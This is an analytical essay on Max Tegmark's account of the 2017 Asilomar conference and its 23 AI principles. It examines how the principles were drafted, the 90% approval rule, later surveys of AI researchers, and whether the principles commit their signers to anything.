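# Max Tegmark's account of the 2017 Asilomar AI conference and its 23 principles

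## The conference and the story Tegmark tells in Life 3.0

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the large-scale risks and benefits of technology, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the coast of California. The epilogue of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI, gives one account of how they came about. Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded FLI in 2014 and helped organize the conference. He presents the principles as proof that AI researchers had reached wide and substantial agreement, which he gives as a reason for optimism.

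The book's title comes from a classification of living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0, because evolution shapes their bodies but they can learn languages, skills and goals, which Tegmark counts as designing their own software. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist, could redesign its hardware too, and he thinks AI may bring it about this century. Much of the book concerns superintelligence, which he defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level.

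Tegmark sorts expert opinion on such machines into camps. Digital utopians expect human-level AI within a century or so and welcome what follows. Techno-skeptics think it is hundreds of years away and see no point in worrying now. Tegmark belongs to what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, whose members think human-level AI could well arrive this century and that a good outcome depends on AI-safety research. This research aims to keep AI systems reliable and in line with what people want. The epilogue is largely about how the movement stopped being marginal.

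### The meeting at Asilomar

According to the programme on FLI's event page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the event began with a workshop on January 4 and 5 for researchers who held FLI grants. The conference followed, lasting two and a half days and ending at lunchtime on Sunday, January 8. Friday's sessions were mostly about jobs and the economy, Saturday's about human-level AI and then superintelligence, and Sunday morning's about law, policy and ethics. Small groups debated draft principles in breakout sessions. The conference had a precedent at the same site, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss safety rules for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms.

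FLI arranged the principles in three groups. Principles 1 to 5, on research issues, cover the aims, funding and culture of AI research. Under Principle 5, for example, rival teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Principles 6 to 18 cover ethics and values, including privacy, the sharing of economic gains and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision). Principles 19 to 23 cover longer-term issues, including superintelligence and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). FLI kept a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed with it.

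Sources differ on how many people attended. Some summaries say only "more than 100". IIIM's *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), a notice from an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, gives the number as 150. The caption to the group photograph in Tegmark's book names 146 people, six of whom arrived after the picture was taken, and marks one more face with a question mark. Conn names 156 people but omits two who appear as speakers in the programme, one of them Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Together the two lists contain 158 names, including FLI's own founders and organizers, so "about 150" is a reasonable figure.

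The names also show some of the range of opinion. Andrew Ng, a leading example of a techno-skeptic in Tegmark's book, attended, as did the digital utopian Ray Kurzweil. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who told Tegmark he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, is on neither list.

### From the Science Museum to Puerto Rico

Tegmark called the epilogue "The Tale of the FLI Team", to match the book's prelude, "The Tale of the Omega Team". In the prelude, which is fiction, a small group inside a company secretly builds a self-improving AI, convinced that someone less idealistic will do it otherwise. The epilogue is about people trying to get AI builders to talk to one another.

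The story opens on January 9, 2017, with Tegmark in a window seat on a flight from San Francisco to Boston. His wife and FLI co-founder, Meia Chita-Tegmark, is asleep beside him after a week of little sleep. Tegmark writes that he has not felt so hopeful about the future of life for a long time, and goes back three years to explain why.

In January 2014 Tegmark was touring with an earlier book and trying to keep a New Year's resolution not to complain about anything without thinking hard about what he could do about it. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, he had complained that human technology was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. In London he visited DeepMind, which Google had just bought for about $650 million, and felt that its attempt to "solve intelligence" might succeed. Two days later he had some free time and visited the Science Museum, where he saw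 locomotives, early computers and exhibits on the history of brain research. He cried in a crowded pedestrian tunnel on the way out. Machines had outdone human muscles and were starting to outdo human minds, and he wondered whether people were making themselves obsolete in finding out what they were.

FLI took shape around the time of that trip. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had agreed to join over dinner in California. Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, promised up to $100,000 a year after an hour-long call, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard, joined shortly afterwards. The group's first project was an opinion piece on AI that Tegmark wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The *New York Times* and other newspapers turned it down, but the *Huffington Post* ran it at the top of its front page.

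The Puerto Rico conference, held from January 2 to 5, 2015, was the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) first attempt to bring leading AI researchers into the discussion. Tegmark wanted to move people "from worrying to working", so that they would stop arguing over how frightened to be and agree on research that could start at once. He had also grown wary of the press. A few months earlier Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, had talked at MIT for an hour about space, and most reporters had picked up only a closing remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". FLI therefore barred journalists from Puerto Rico and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal afterwards who said what. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives candour as the reason for both measures. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong,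 FLI did not make the event public until it was over.

By Tegmark's account, the result was a remarkable consensus, and almost everyone present signed an open letter in favour of AI-safety research. They agreed on what to work on, but less on when human-level AI would arrive. In a poll of the AI researchers there, the median answer was 2055, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years or more.

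The most dramatic pages of the epilogue concern Musk's donation. On December 27, 2014, over a bad line to Uruguay, Musk told Tegmark he did not think the plan would work. He feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless developers profess concern without acting on it. They talked it through, the call dropped, and Musk emailed to offer $5 million over three years, wondering whether it should be $10 million. Fifteen minutes before the session where Musk was to announce the gift, his assistant rang to say he might not go through with it, because SpaceX did not want publicity to compete with a rocket launch two days away. They settled on announcing the gift to the room without the sum and swearing everyone to silence until after the launch.

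In FLI's press notice of January 15, carried in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk explains the gift by pointing to the open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But according to Tegmark's epilogue, Musk had offered the money six days before the conference opened, and the prospect of it had already spurred FLI to look for research topics and build support for them. His account, franker than the press notice, shows that FLI worked on building a consensus and securing funding at the same time.

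### How AI safety became mainstream

Tegmark describes the change after Puerto Rico as a series of steps. First, researchers who had kept quiet about the subject found at the meeting that they were not alone. Then, on January 11, Musk posted a link to the open letter, which soon had more than eight thousand signatures. Its main point, in Tegmark's summary, was that AI research should aim at beneficial intelligence rather than undirected intelligence, an idea repeated in Principle 1. He argues that after the letter, critics could no longer easily dismiss people who worried about AI as not understanding it, because that charge would now apply to many of the field's leading figures.

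The donation made the third step possible. About three hundred teams applied for grants totaling some $100 million, and a review panel chose 37. Scores of technical papers and dozens of workshops followed over the next two years, with many of the workshops held at ordinary AI conferences. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked at the Asilomar workshop that FLI had succeeded in founding a research field, because the meetings had become boring. Tegmark also lists new institutions, including OpenAI, which Musk and other entrepreneurs launched with a billion-dollar commitment, and a partnership of six large technology companies.

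Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) supports Tegmark's figures for the grants. It explains why the charitable funder added $1,186,000 to the programme, and it also reports 37 projects and nearly 300 applicants. It puts the share of Musk's gift available for this first round at about $6 million. Open Philanthropy was impressed with FLI on the whole, but it recorded some friction that Tegmark leaves out. It found fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. The schedule was tight, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy is not a fully independent source, though. It disclosed friendships and past working ties between its staff and people in the programme, FLI staff reviewed the page before publication, and Open Philanthropy later helped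 sponsor the Asilomar conference.

It is harder to say how much of the growth FLI caused. Tegmark credits a rising share of the workshops to researchers who gave their own time and money, and he notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had fuelled the public debate in 2014, before the Puerto Rico conference. The epilogue places FLI near the start of a sequence of events but does not show that the later events would not have happened without it.

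### "On the same team"

On the last morning at Asilomar, Tegmark stood at the side of the auditorium and watched the audience listen to a discussion of AI and law. He was surprised to feel deeply moved. In Puerto Rico, he had viewed most AI researchers with respect and some fear, as people he and his worried colleagues had to win over. He writes that it now seemed obvious that "we were all on the same team". He thought even superintelligence and existential risk had become respectable topics.

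Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, saw the same change in what people were willing to say aloud. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, he called the meeting in part a "coming-out party for AI safety research". He recalled a talk about a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, only to learn that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. But Alexander's conclusion was less enthusiastic than Tegmark's. He thought the conference had done a great job of making everyone aware that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". That awareness matters because researchers who expect approval will speak up and apply for grants, but it would produce the same warm feeling in an auditorium even if the agreement were shallow. The Future of Life Institute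 had also picked the audience, and its *Asilomar AI Principles* describes its AI conferences as "invite-only".

Tegmark gives two reasons for his new optimism. The first is that the AI community has come together, and he now works with the people he once had to persuade. The second is that FLI's success has ended the fatalism that brought him to tears in London. He reasons that if a "ragtag bunch of unpaid volunteers" could make a difference, people in general could do far more by working together.

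The first reason depends on how real the agreement was. The epilogue itself reveals a weakness in the second. FLI's founders were volunteers, but within a year they had Hawking as a co-author, the founders of DeepMind on a conference committee and $10 million from Musk. Their success shows what a well-connected group could do when AI researchers were ready to listen. It is much weaker evidence of what readers can achieve by following Tegmark's advice to vote, to shop and read the news with care, and to talk about AI with friends.

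Tegmark recommends "mindful optimism", a term he borrows from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who spoke at Asilomar. It is the expectation that things will go well if people plan carefully and work for them, unlike the unconditional expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. Tegmark thinks it requires a positive picture of the future. A student who came to him for career advice and could imagine only a cancer ward or a fatal accident would plan badly, he says, and a society whose films about the future are mostly dystopian is doing much the same. He also takes from Brynjolfsson the point that people will not give something up for a joint project unless they can imagine a larger gain from it. He advises repairing society before AI takes off, by updating laws, settling international conflicts and sharing wealth more widely. Because his optimism is conditional, a bad outcome would not by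 itself prove him wrong.

Tegmark had a stake in the conference, and he does not hide it. He sat on the scientific committee and the local organizing team, gave the welcome address, and moderated the panel on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He had helped raise the money from Musk and Tallinn, who both also sponsored Asilomar. With Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark, he gave up sleep and lunches to compile the drafts of the principles. Some of the early praise also came from an organization with ties to FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded, as he had FLI. In the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), its director called the meeting "an important moment in the development of AI".

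He also began writing on the flight home, the day after the meeting ended, when he was tired and elated and no one could yet know what the principles would change. He must have added to the text later, since it mentions more than a thousand AI researchers who signed after FLI put the principles online, but the tone remains elated. Before the meeting, FLI had been less sure of what it would find. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the conference's purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist".

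## How the principles were drafted and what the 90% rule shows

### From other people's reports to a final vote

FLI began by looking for a shared vision in existing documents. Stanford University, the White House and the IEEE, the world's largest organization of technical professionals, had recently published long reports on AI with recommendations, and a partnership of technology companies had issued its founding tenets. According to Tegmark, Lucas Perry of FLI read every such document the team had found and extracted the opinions. In a "marathon effort" that Aguirre started, the team then merged similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic wording, and added influential views that people had expressed only in talks or conversation.

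The merged list still had ambiguities and contradictions. In the month before the conference, FLI sent it to the participants, asked them for improvements and new principles, and revised it heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They refined some, added new ones, and wrote competing versions of several. FLI then surveyed all attendees on each version of each principle.

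Some principles got more than 97% support, and Tegmark writes that the organizers were astonished. He adds that this consensus "allowed us to set a high bar" of 90%. Read literally, this means FLI chose the threshold after it had seen the votes. That weakens the figure a little, since organizers who know the results can pick a threshold that leaves them a list of a convenient length. But 90% is still a demanding threshold, and it excluded some of Tegmark's own favourites. Most participants then endorsed the whole list on a sign-up sheet passed round the auditorium.

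The Future of Life Institute's web account describes the same steps in much the same order, but it is not an independent check on the book because its byline is "The FLI Team", which includes Tegmark.

Scott Alexander gives a less flattering account in his Slate Star Codex notes. He recalls a lunch session where attendees were supposed to discuss the drafts, perhaps reword them, and decide which ones they supported. Most of the drafts struck him as "generic platitudes", such as the idea that the benefits of AI should go to everybody, and he found it hilarious to watch brilliant people argue over them. At his own table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral principle behind each draft and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables described reactions ranging from eye-rolling to real emotional investment, and his girlfriend reported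 that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

Alexander's notes support the claim that attendees debated the text, and Tegmark calls the discussions "sometimes contentious". The notes also show that the people at Alexander's table agreed after a skilled moderator had walked them through the arguments. AI researchers who did not attend had no such session, so we cannot assume that they would have voted the same way.

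### The principle that fell at 88%

Tegmark names only one of the rejected principles, "Consciousness caution", in an endnote. It held that, as there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about "whether or not advanced AI would possess or require consciousness or feelings". The principle went through many versions. The last replaced the controversial word "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but still got only 88%.

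Tegmark does not explain in the endnote why this was one of his favourites, but the book's chapter on consciousness suggests a reason. He argues there that a universe without conscious beings would have no meaning. Borrowing the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's image of a "play for empty benches", he warns that AI could bring about such a future. In his view, if machines replace humans, it matters enormously whether they experience anything, and a researcher who assumes an answer either way has skipped the question he cares about most.

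The rejected text closely resembles Principle 19, which says that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities because there is no consensus. Both call for caution, but the rejected text received 88% support, just short of the required 90%. That gap is two people among 100 voters, or three among 150. Some of the principles that passed may have had only a few more supporters, so the vote doesn't show that attendees were divided over consciousness but united on the other 23 points.

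### What 90% support for each principle implies

"Consensus" can mean that nearly everyone at Asilomar supported each principle, that nearly everyone there was willing to sign all 23, that AI researchers in general agreed, or that the public did. The survey measured support for individual principles, and the sign-up sheet measured willingness to endorse the whole list. FLI collected no evidence at Asilomar about people who were not there, although Tegmark's optimism depends on the views of the wider field.

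Even among the people who voted, 90% support for each principle does not show how many supported the full list. Suppose that 150 people vote and exactly 135 of them, or 90%, support each principle, leaving 15 opponents each time. If the same 15 people oppose every principle, the other 135 support the full list. If ten of the principles are each opposed by a separate group of 15, all 150 people oppose at least one principle and nobody supports the full list. The number who support the full list could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 135.

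If the votes on each principle were independent, the expected share supporting all 23 would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. The true share was almost certainly higher, because votes on such a list are correlated. A person who accepts that AI should benefit as many people as possible (Principle 14) will probably also accept that its economic gains should be shared broadly (Principle 15). Someone who finds talk of superintelligence silly may reject several of the longer-term principles.

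Some principles also received much more than 90% support. If all 23 had received exactly 97%, and votes on each were independent, about 50% of voters would have supported the whole list. In the worst case, where no voter opposed more than one principle, 31% would still have supported all 23, since opponents would make up 69% of voters (23 × 3%). But Tegmark does not say how many principles reached 97%.

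The sign-up sheet is therefore better evidence of support for the whole list than the survey is. But Tegmark says only that "most" endorsed the list, which could mean 55% or 95%. Signing is also less exact than voting for each item, because people can sign a list while doubting parts of it, as some signers later said they did. The sheet also passed among colleagues and funders, so people did not sign in secret. FLI's website at first described the result more modestly than the book does. Inverse quoted the site as saying that the signers were "those wishing to associate their name with the list" and that the list was open to differing interpretations.

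Neither the book nor the web account gives the number of people who answered the survey or the tally for each principle. The only figures available are above 97% for some principles, at least 90% for all 23, and 88% for one that failed. The number of possible voters, about 150, is also approximate. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives "over 1000" participants, which must be a mistake.

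Both accounts give the 90% as a share of the attendees or participants, not of those who answered the survey, so the missing response count matters. If 100 of 150 attendees had returned the survey and 90 had backed a principle, organizers might well report 90% support, although only 60% of those present had backed it. There is no sign that so many people abstained, but nobody can rule it out without the count.

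### From the room to the field

The range of participants is the best argument that the vote reflected wider agreement. Researchers came from universities and from DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu. Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that many of the prestigious AI researchers present were publicly skeptical of superintelligence. A principle about existential risk therefore needed support from more than the people already worried about that risk to reach 90%.

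But FLI had chosen the guests. Some held FLI grants and so had a professional interest in Principle 2, which calls for funding the kind of research they did. Many others were not AI researchers. The group photograph includes economists, lawyers, philosophers and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Alexander had told the organizers that he was "totally unqualified" to attend. So 90% support among the attendees does not imply 90% support among the AI researchers. For example, if 60 of 100 voters were AI researchers and all ten opponents of a principle were among them, 83% of the researchers would have supported it.

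Most attendees were American or European, according to Alexander, and while discussing arms races they realized that they lacked good contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

The 90% rule also ensures that every statement that survives has at least 90% support, however divided the group is. This is a sensible way to find out what people agree about, which was FLI's stated aim, but it does not measure how much they agree. Measuring that requires knowing how many drafts failed. If 23 of 25 drafts passed, the attendees had few differences, but if 23 of 100 passed, they disagreed about most of what FLI put to them. The rival versions also made high support more likely, because FLI could keep whichever wording did best.

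The people who signed later cannot make up for this, because they selected themselves. In early 2017 Inverse counted 892 AI and robotics researchers and 1,445 others among the signers. By spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute's principles page gave a total of 5,720. The Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides the same total into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, although an older line on the institute's page still gives 1,200 and 2,342. The researchers' share has thus fallen from 38% to 31%.

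These totals show that the principles attracted support well beyond the conference, but nobody knows how many people read the list and decided not to sign. The number of signatures is also not especially large for FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatures for the letter from the Puerto Rico conference and 31,810 for a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

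Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, defended the principles on grounds that do not depend on the vote. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn 2017), he said he had signed because Stanford, the IEEE and the White House had each issued recommendations, and he thought the field now needed someone to consolidate them. He called FLI's work "something like a meta-analysis". The comparison is loose, because a meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies under explicit rules for selecting and weighing them, while FLI published no such rules and added opinions from talks.

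Still, one of Lin's points helps Tegmark. If several groups had independently arrived at similar recommendations, that would be some evidence of agreement outside Asilomar. But neither the book nor FLI's web account shows which reports lay behind which principles, so readers can't judge how strong that evidence would be.

Lin gave Tegmark less support on whose consensus the principles represented. He told Conn that "there is no AI community", only a patchwork of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists. Unlike architects or lawyers, they have no required training, licence or shared professional code. He similarly told Gizmodo that the principles were an attempt to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity". On this view, nobody at Asilomar had the standing to speak for AI researchers as a whole.

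### What wider surveys have found

The lack of a defined profession also makes AI researchers hard to survey, but several teams have tried. Katja Grace, who was at Asilomar, has led a series of surveys for the research group AI Impacts, and in its *FAQ* she explains a method quite unlike FLI's. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in any of six leading AI venues. The invitation did not mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. The team also paid respondents. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

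In 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported survey results showing "broad agreement" that research on minimizing AI's risks should have higher priority. Earlier surveys suggest how this opinion developed. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI-safety research more than it did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which defines safety broadly, put the share at 68% in a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, it was 69%.

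In the year before Asilomar, only about half of the researchers surveyed wanted more emphasis on safety. This is consistent with the vote, because the questions were different. Principle 2 says that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, and a researcher who thought existing efforts were about right could agree with that. But it suggests that the field was still split on whether to do more, despite the near-unanimity at Asilomar. The field then moved towards Tegmark's position, and a solid majority now holds it, though later surveys have found nothing close to 97% support.

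Wanting more safety research is also different from putting existential risk first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from a summer 2024 survey in which researchers named, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still think catastrophic risks deserve more study, so these results are compatible with those of AI Impacts. But they count against reading Asilomar as a sign that existential risk had become a leading concern of the field. Tegmark claimed only that it had become a respectable topic.

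O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organization focused on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that its questions got similar answers across several wordings, and that the other team's survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure matches the number of people who started the survey, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Neither sample is perfect, but both teams published their numbers, so outsiders can assess the surveys in a way they can't assess FLI's vote.

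The newest survey suggests greater alarm. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Whether to slow development is a separate question from how much priority safety research deserves, and a slowdown goes further than the Asilomar AI Principles, none of which calls for one.

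FLI did not ask the public about the principles, an omission that Blue and Hogan criticize. Later polling suggests that the public would have been harder to persuade. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with respondents to a 2023 survey of the British public. The two groups named the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. And 36% of the public did not expect AI to have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

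## Whether the principles commit their signers to anything

Tegmark's case for optimism depends on the principles having content, since people can agree almost unanimously on a list that rules nothing out. Tegmark writes that the organizers were struck by how strong the principles were, as well as by the level of agreement. He concedes that some sound about as controversial as "Peace, love and motherhood are valuable". But he says many "have real teeth", which is easiest to see by negating them. For example, anyone who declares "Superintelligence is impossible!" violates Principle 19, and anyone who calls research on reducing existential risk from AI a total waste violates Principle 21.

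### The negation test

Tegmark does not spell out the reasoning behind these examples, but it seems to be the negation test. Under this test, a principle has content if informed people hold a view inconsistent with it, because the principle then takes a side in a real dispute. If nobody holds such a view, the principle is a platitude.

A statement can pass the test without committing anyone to anything. "There is life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons" has a disputed negation, yet a person can believe it and act exactly as before. Whether a principle commits its signers also depends on whether anything they could do would break it.

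Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI's capabilities, does commit its signers to something, because the possibility of superintelligence was still disputed. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) reports that two years after the conference, more than 1,200 people filled a hall in Brooklyn to hear the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers discuss it. But the principle gives no dates, so a techno-skeptic who expects human-level AI in three hundred years can sign it. It also restricts only opinions, so no company or government has to change its conduct to comply.

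Tegmark's second example doesn't quite work, because someone can call the research a waste and still accept Principle 21. The principle calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", where "their" refers to the risks of AI. Someone who thinks AI has no realistic chance of causing extinction will put the expected impact of that risk near zero, so a commensurate effort would also be near zero. Calling the research a waste conflicts with the principle only if the risk is appreciable, which is the point in dispute.

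The negation test is also in tension with the 90% rule. A principle needs opponents to pass the test, but the rule removed any draft that many attendees opposed. Few people at Asilomar, then, held the views that the principles exclude. The list could still constrain people who did not attend, or bind attendees to duties they accepted but would find inconvenient.

### Four principles and their opponents

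Principle 5 comes closest to creating an inconvenient duty. Under it, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hardly anyone would defend corner-cutting, but people disagreed about how to prevent it. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* transcribes remarks from the conference's superintelligence panel. Hassabis suggested that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols. He feared a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety is cut because it does not add to an AI's capability. Bostrom thought the speed of progress was hard to change, and put more hope in the leading team being far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. His idea is compatible with Principle 5, but it relies on one team's lead rather than on agreement among rivals.

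A laboratory that skipped tests to beat a competitor would break Principle 5. The principle asks teams to cooperate "actively", so a careful laboratory that kept its safety methods to itself, as the fictional Omega Team does, might break it too. But the principle doesn't specify any safety standards, and an accused laboratory could reply that it had met its own. It also doesn't explain how to get rivals to cooperate. Lin told Conn that a cooperative culture had to come first and would be hard to build. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider discussed Principle 4, on research culture, and warned that some organizations, including governments, might not follow such ideals.

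Principle 14 is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Nobody was arguing that AI should benefit as few people as possible, but a person can reject the principle without wanting that. Lin told Conn that the principle implicitly adopts consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. Such reasoning, he said, might justify severely harming a small group if the wider community became happier overall. A philosopher who puts rights first could therefore reject "as many people as possible" as the goal. The principle thus commits its signers to something, but probably not to what most of them had in mind.

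Principles 14 and 15 call for the benefits of AI to be shared widely, but it is hard to say what conduct would break them. Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he pointed out that the two principles could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI and enormous wealth for the owners of large systems. The word "empower" in Principle 14 partly rules out that reading, since a subsistence payment gives nobody much power. But the words "as possible" let a company say that it could not have shared more.

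It is easier to find opponents of Principle 18, which holds that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. In an endnote, Tegmark cites a US official "seemingly wanting a military AI arms race". Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told the Future of Life Institute that militaries were already in the kind of race the principle opposes. He expected them to field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians.

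The principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons assigns no duty to anyone in particular. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the list, made this objection in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He fervently hoped there would be no such race, but complained that the principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". A race takes at least two parties, and each can blame the other. One side might make its weapons more accurate while denying that it is racing, and promise that all will be well if the other side relaxes. "So what force does the principle have?" he asked. A signer could even build an autonomous weapon and argue that it would deter a race. Stefano Ermon of Stanford came closer to a commitment when he told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want his own contributions used to develop weapons, since other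 people could at least check whether he worked on them.

Under Principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The governments and companies most likely to oppose this are those that want superintelligence for their own advantage, but few would admit to that. As Lin told Conn, everyone will say that their own ethics is the best and that others should follow it.

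People who share a goal can cite the same principle for opposite policies, as Musk and Bostrom could with Principle 23. Big Think reports that Musk told the panel he wanted AI power to be available to anyone, because a small group that controlled it could become dictators. In the Trustless Computing Association's transcription, Bostrom said that a slow transition was plausible only if a single project had no rivals. He thought this might favour a society in which AI was restricted and unified.

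The word "only" could make this the strictest of the 23 principles. Read literally, it forbids building superintelligence until people have found some widely shared ideals and a way to serve everyone. But it does not specify who decides when that has happened. In 2017 nobody could build superintelligence, so a developer could violate the principle only by having the wrong aim.

### What signers understood by Principles 19 and 21

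Weld's interview shows that a signature can reveal little about the signer's views. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles, and the list did not reflect which ones mattered most. He said many would hold just as well if one replaced "artificial intelligence" with biotech or pesticides. He signed because he thought the underlying spirit was right and it was important to move forward.

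He agreed with Principle 19 as written, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman general AI might arrive very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, interpreted the principle differently. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI-safety researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Planning on that basis may be prudent, but it is itself a strong assumption about upper limits. Both men supported the principle, but they would use it to justify different priorities.

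Weld readily endorsed Principle 21 but was uneasy about what it implied. "How could I disagree?" he asked, but said that people should not spend very much time worrying about existential risk from AI. He would have preferred more discussion of narrow systems that can do damage. His example was an automated trading program, far less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing system, that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

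Lin objected to the word "commensurate" in Principle 21. He asked Conn to imagine a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. A commensurate response could be based on the probability, the damage, or the expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. People would ignore the risk if they considered only its probability, but would put it near the top of their list if they considered only the damage.

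Multiplying does not settle the matter either. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives, far too few to make it a leading priority. If it would also prevent ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss is about 100 million. Lin worried that such large numbers "might break the math" and mislead people into focusing on remote dangers. The phrase "expected impact" suggests that signers should multiply, but it leaves open whether future people count and whether the method is reliable at such tiny probabilities. Two signers who agree on every fact about a risk could therefore still differ enormously on how much to spend on it.

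### Whether superintelligence had become respectable

None of this refutes Tegmark's more modest claim that superintelligence and existential risk had become respectable topics, since a topic can be respectable without being anyone's priority. As evidence, he first compares the principles with the 2015 open letter, whose most frightening word was "pitfalls". He writes that there was "no way" the people in Puerto Rico could have adopted the Asilomar AI Principles.

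He may be right, but a mild letter mainly shows what FLI thought people would sign in 2015, and doesn't show what they would have refused to sign. By his own account, the Puerto Rico conference also had a superintelligence panel, which he moderated and where serious risks were discussed. Three of its eight members, Musk, Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman, were also on the Asilomar panel. The subject was soon debated in public too. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a debate that a technology-policy foundation held that June on whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity, in which the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin took part. So some of the change Tegmark noticed at Asilomar had happened well before it.

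His second piece of evidence is the Asilomar panel. He writes that all nine members agreed that superintelligence would probably be developed and that safety research was important. According to Pepping's *AI Superintelligence* (2017), the video opens with about three minutes of quick questions that panelists could answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". The Marketing AI Institute's blog post *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports the answers. All nine thought superintelligence was possible. When asked whether it would happen, everyone said yes except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was clearly joking. The author Sam Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it.

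This largely supports the first half of Tegmark's summary, though Big Think says only that "most" agreed. The panel was less united on how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute reports that some members expected years and others days, while 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* describes a consensus on years, with Musk the exception. The Trustless Computing Association wrote that all of them thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. That looks like a misreading, because the panel was asked how long superintelligence would take once human-level AI existed.

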